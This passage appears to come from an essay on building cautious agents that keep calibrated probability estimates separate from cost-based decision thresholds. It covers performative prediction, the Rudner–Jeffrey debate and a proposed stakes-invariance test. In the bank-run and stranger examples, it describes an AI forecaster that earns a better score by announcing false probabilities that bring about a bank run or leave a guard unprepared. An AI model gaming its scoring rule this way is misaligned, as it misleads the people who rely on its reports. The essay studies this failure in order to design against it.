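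Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop the assumption. They call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the prediction. If the AI announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

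p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast is accurate at 10%, 60% and 90%, where the last term is zero. The average squared penalty is 0.09 at 10% or 90% and 0.24 at 60%. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the true probability becomes 94.6% and the average penalty falls to 0.054. The scoring rule therefore rewards the AI for a false report that nearly guarantees a bank run, because a nearly certain event is easy to predict.

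The estimator can also get a lower penalty by understating the threat. Suppose a stranger attacks with a probability of 5% plus 0.4 times the announced threat estimate, because visible suspicion provokes him. The only accurate announcement is 8.3%, with an average penalty of 0.076. Announcing zero lowers the chance of attack to 5% and the average penalty to 0.05, but a guard who believes the announcement will be unprepared for the attacks that still come.

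Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the probabilities it brings about. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no predictions, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired if the forecast's influence has a known limit. They prove that this is impossible for predictions with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in his model.

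Another approach is to train the estimator to ignore its own influence. If developers repeatedly fit it to the outcomes that followed its last forecasts, treating those outcomes as given, it tends to settle at or near a fixed point, where its forecasts match the outcomes they lead to. Such forecasts are honest but can still cause harm. In the bank example, a forecast of 90% is as accurate as one of 10%, and an agent that expects hostility from everyone and provokes it may be perfectly calibrated. A calibration check will not detect this problem, so the guard has to estimate how likely an attack would be under each response. Its predictions about the responses it did not choose are then difficult to score.

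### Can a probability be free of values?

Separating the estimate from the threshold assumes that someone can estimate a probability without considering how bad each error would be. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concludes that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work.

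Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agrees that accepting a hypothesis would require such judgements. He concludes that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave the decisions to others, rather than accept hypotheses themselves. He considers the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive it. Because the harm from being wrong depends on how the vaccine is used, no single level of evidence is the right one for accepting the hypothesis. The same is true of "this stranger is hostile" when some people will use the answer to decide whether to lock a door and others to decide whether to shoot. Jeffrey does not present his view as fully satisfactory, but the calibrated design follows it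 closely.

Rudner had already considered the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities. He replied that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. If accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, so does determining a probability.

An estimator that finds a 6% and a 12% chance of hostility equally plausible can report the average, 9%, which has the lowest expected penalty under a proper scoring rule. This calculation doesn't depend on how harmful a miss would be, although that harm should affect how much evidence to collect.

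Rudner's point applies more strongly to the choices made before anyone calculates a probability, such as which records to use, what counts as hostile, which model to fit and when to stop. Suppose one reasonable model gives 6% and another 12%, and an analyst who dreads a miss publishes the second. If the threshold for action is 10%, that choice leads to action, although the analyst has not altered any figure. Another analyst might take two samples of 100 strangers from a population in which 8% are hostile and publish the higher share. The published figure will average about 9.5%, even though both counts are correct. Counting rude strangers as hostile would raise it further.

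An estimator's output can therefore match its model exactly and still reflect its makers' fears. Checking the estimates against new cases in their natural proportions will reveal much of this bias, if someone observes the outcomes. When everyone avoids certain strangers, there may be no outcomes to check, and the estimate then depends largely on the makers' choices. It then helps to settle the definitions and the choice of model before seeing the results, or to have two teams with opposite stakes build separate estimates. If the teams arrive at 4% and 15%, the guard can see how much the estimate depends on judgement where the evidence doesn't settle it.

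Rudner wanted scientists to keep pursuing objectivity and to become "precise about what value judgments are being and might have been made". A written cost ratio makes the value judgments in the decision explicit, and a record of the rejected models and definitions does the same for the estimate. In practice, his argument and Jeffrey's both support keeping these records.

### Four designs compared

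The table compares four ways to build a cautious agent. An *end-to-end policy* is a system trained to go straight from the evidence to an action, without first producing a probability.

| Design | Honest estimate | Reuse for other decisions | Audit | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted estimate, fixed cut-off | No | Poor | Outcomes reveal the error but not whether it was deliberate | Someone else adds caution to a number that already contains it |
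| Cost-weighted estimate, corrected afterwards | Yes, if the correction fits | Good after a check on ordinary cases | Needs the weight and a labelled sample | The weight had less effect than expected, so the correction goes too far |
| Calibrated estimate, explicit threshold | Yes, if the estimator has no conflicting stake | Good wherever the costs are known | Estimate and cost ratio can each be checked alone | Errors near a low threshold, or among strangers nobody trusts |
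| End-to-end policy | No estimate to judge | None | Only by observing choices under different stakes | Old caution continues after the stakes change |

The calibrated design is the best default, because an auditor who disagrees with a decision can find out whether the estimate or the cost ratio was at fault. One weakness, which the table understates, is that nothing forces the agent to use the estimate it reports. To prevent this, designers can have ordinary code compare the estimate with the threshold and choose the action. They should also train the estimator only on its scoring rule. If they also train it on rewards from the final decision, and those rewards reflect different costs from those behind the threshold, they recreate the blamed estimator.

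Cost-weighting with a correction is mainly useful for models too simple to be accurate everywhere. An end-to-end policy may make excellent decisions if the task never changes and feedback is plentiful. A thermostat, for example, does not need to report probabilities. But the lack of an estimate is a serious drawback in an agent that judges other agents, since people will want to know whether it refused someone because it thought them dangerous or because the stakes were high.

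An engineer has little reason to choose the distorted design. It makes sense mainly when someone else controls the cut-off and the engineer cannot change it, for example in an old alarm that always sounds at 50%. Even then, the engineer can store the accurate estimate and send the alarm an inflated copy.

### Changing the stakes but not the evidence

Jeffrey's vaccine example suggests a simple test of whether caution has biased an estimate. The probability that the batch is safe should be the same whether children or monkeys will receive it. In a *stakes-invariance test*, the tester gives an estimator the same evidence several times, changes only the costs of the errors, and checks that the reported probability does not change. The orchard studies ran this test on people, whose estimates moved by a few percentage points.

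The table shows what three agents would do with a stranger who has a 5% chance of being hostile.

| Agent | Cost ratio 1 | Cost ratio 9 | Cost ratio 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate, threshold adjusted to the costs | 5%, trusts | 5%, trusts | 5%, takes precautions |
| Estimate inflated by the current cost ratio, cut-off 50% | 5%, trusts | 32%, trusts | 84%, takes precautions |
| Estimate always inflated ninefold, cut-off 50% | 32%, trusts | 32%, trusts | 32%, trusts |

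The first two agents make the same choices and differ only in their reports. The third passes the test even though its estimate is far too high, because its inflation does not depend on the stated costs. A calibration check would reveal this error, since only 5% of the strangers it rates at 32% are hostile. Its choices are another clue, because an agent that ignores a cost ratio of 99 has not understood the stakes or cannot act on them. A tester should therefore record the action as well as the probability.

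Checking calibration requires knowing who was hostile, which selective feedback often prevents. The stakes-invariance test doesn't require knowing outcomes, so a tester can apply it even to strangers the agent never trusts.

Reports from people and language models vary even when the stakes don't change, so the tester also has to repeat some cases with the same stakes to measure that variation. Log-odds are the best scale for comparing reports, because an agent that puts all its caution into its estimate will shift every report by the same amount on that scale, which is 2.40 when the cost ratio rises from 9 to 99. If repeated reports on the same case typically differ by 1, the average difference over 100 cases has a standard error of 0.1, so even a tenth of the full shift would probably be detectable. Reports that scatter more when the stakes change, but do not rise on average, suggest confusion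 instead of caution.

A program that never receives the stakes as an input will pass automatically, even if its developers' fear of misses shaped the training data, so the test has to cover the developers' whole procedure. Two groups can build estimators from the same records, one after hearing that a miss would be a disaster and the other after hearing that it would be a nuisance. If the first group's program gives higher estimates for the same strangers, the stakes have influenced the choice of data, definitions or model. This is expensive, but it tests the part of Rudner's argument that changing the prompt cannot test.

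The hardest part of the test is changing the stakes without changing the evidence. A guard who learns that a shed contains gold should raise the estimated probability that a visitor is a thief, because gold attracts thieves. A careless tester would record this sound reasoning as bias. The tester should keep the gold in the shed and vary something the visitor cannot know about, such as whether the owner has insured it.

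If the tester measures beliefs through bets, the stakes should also be small. Jeffrey notes that someone who thinks a hypothesis is four times as likely to be true as false should accept an even bet of $1, but might sensibly refuse one of $1,000. Refusing the larger bet may show only that the person cannot afford to lose $1,000. Jeffrey compares betting odds to a mercury thermometer, which is reliable only within a certain range.
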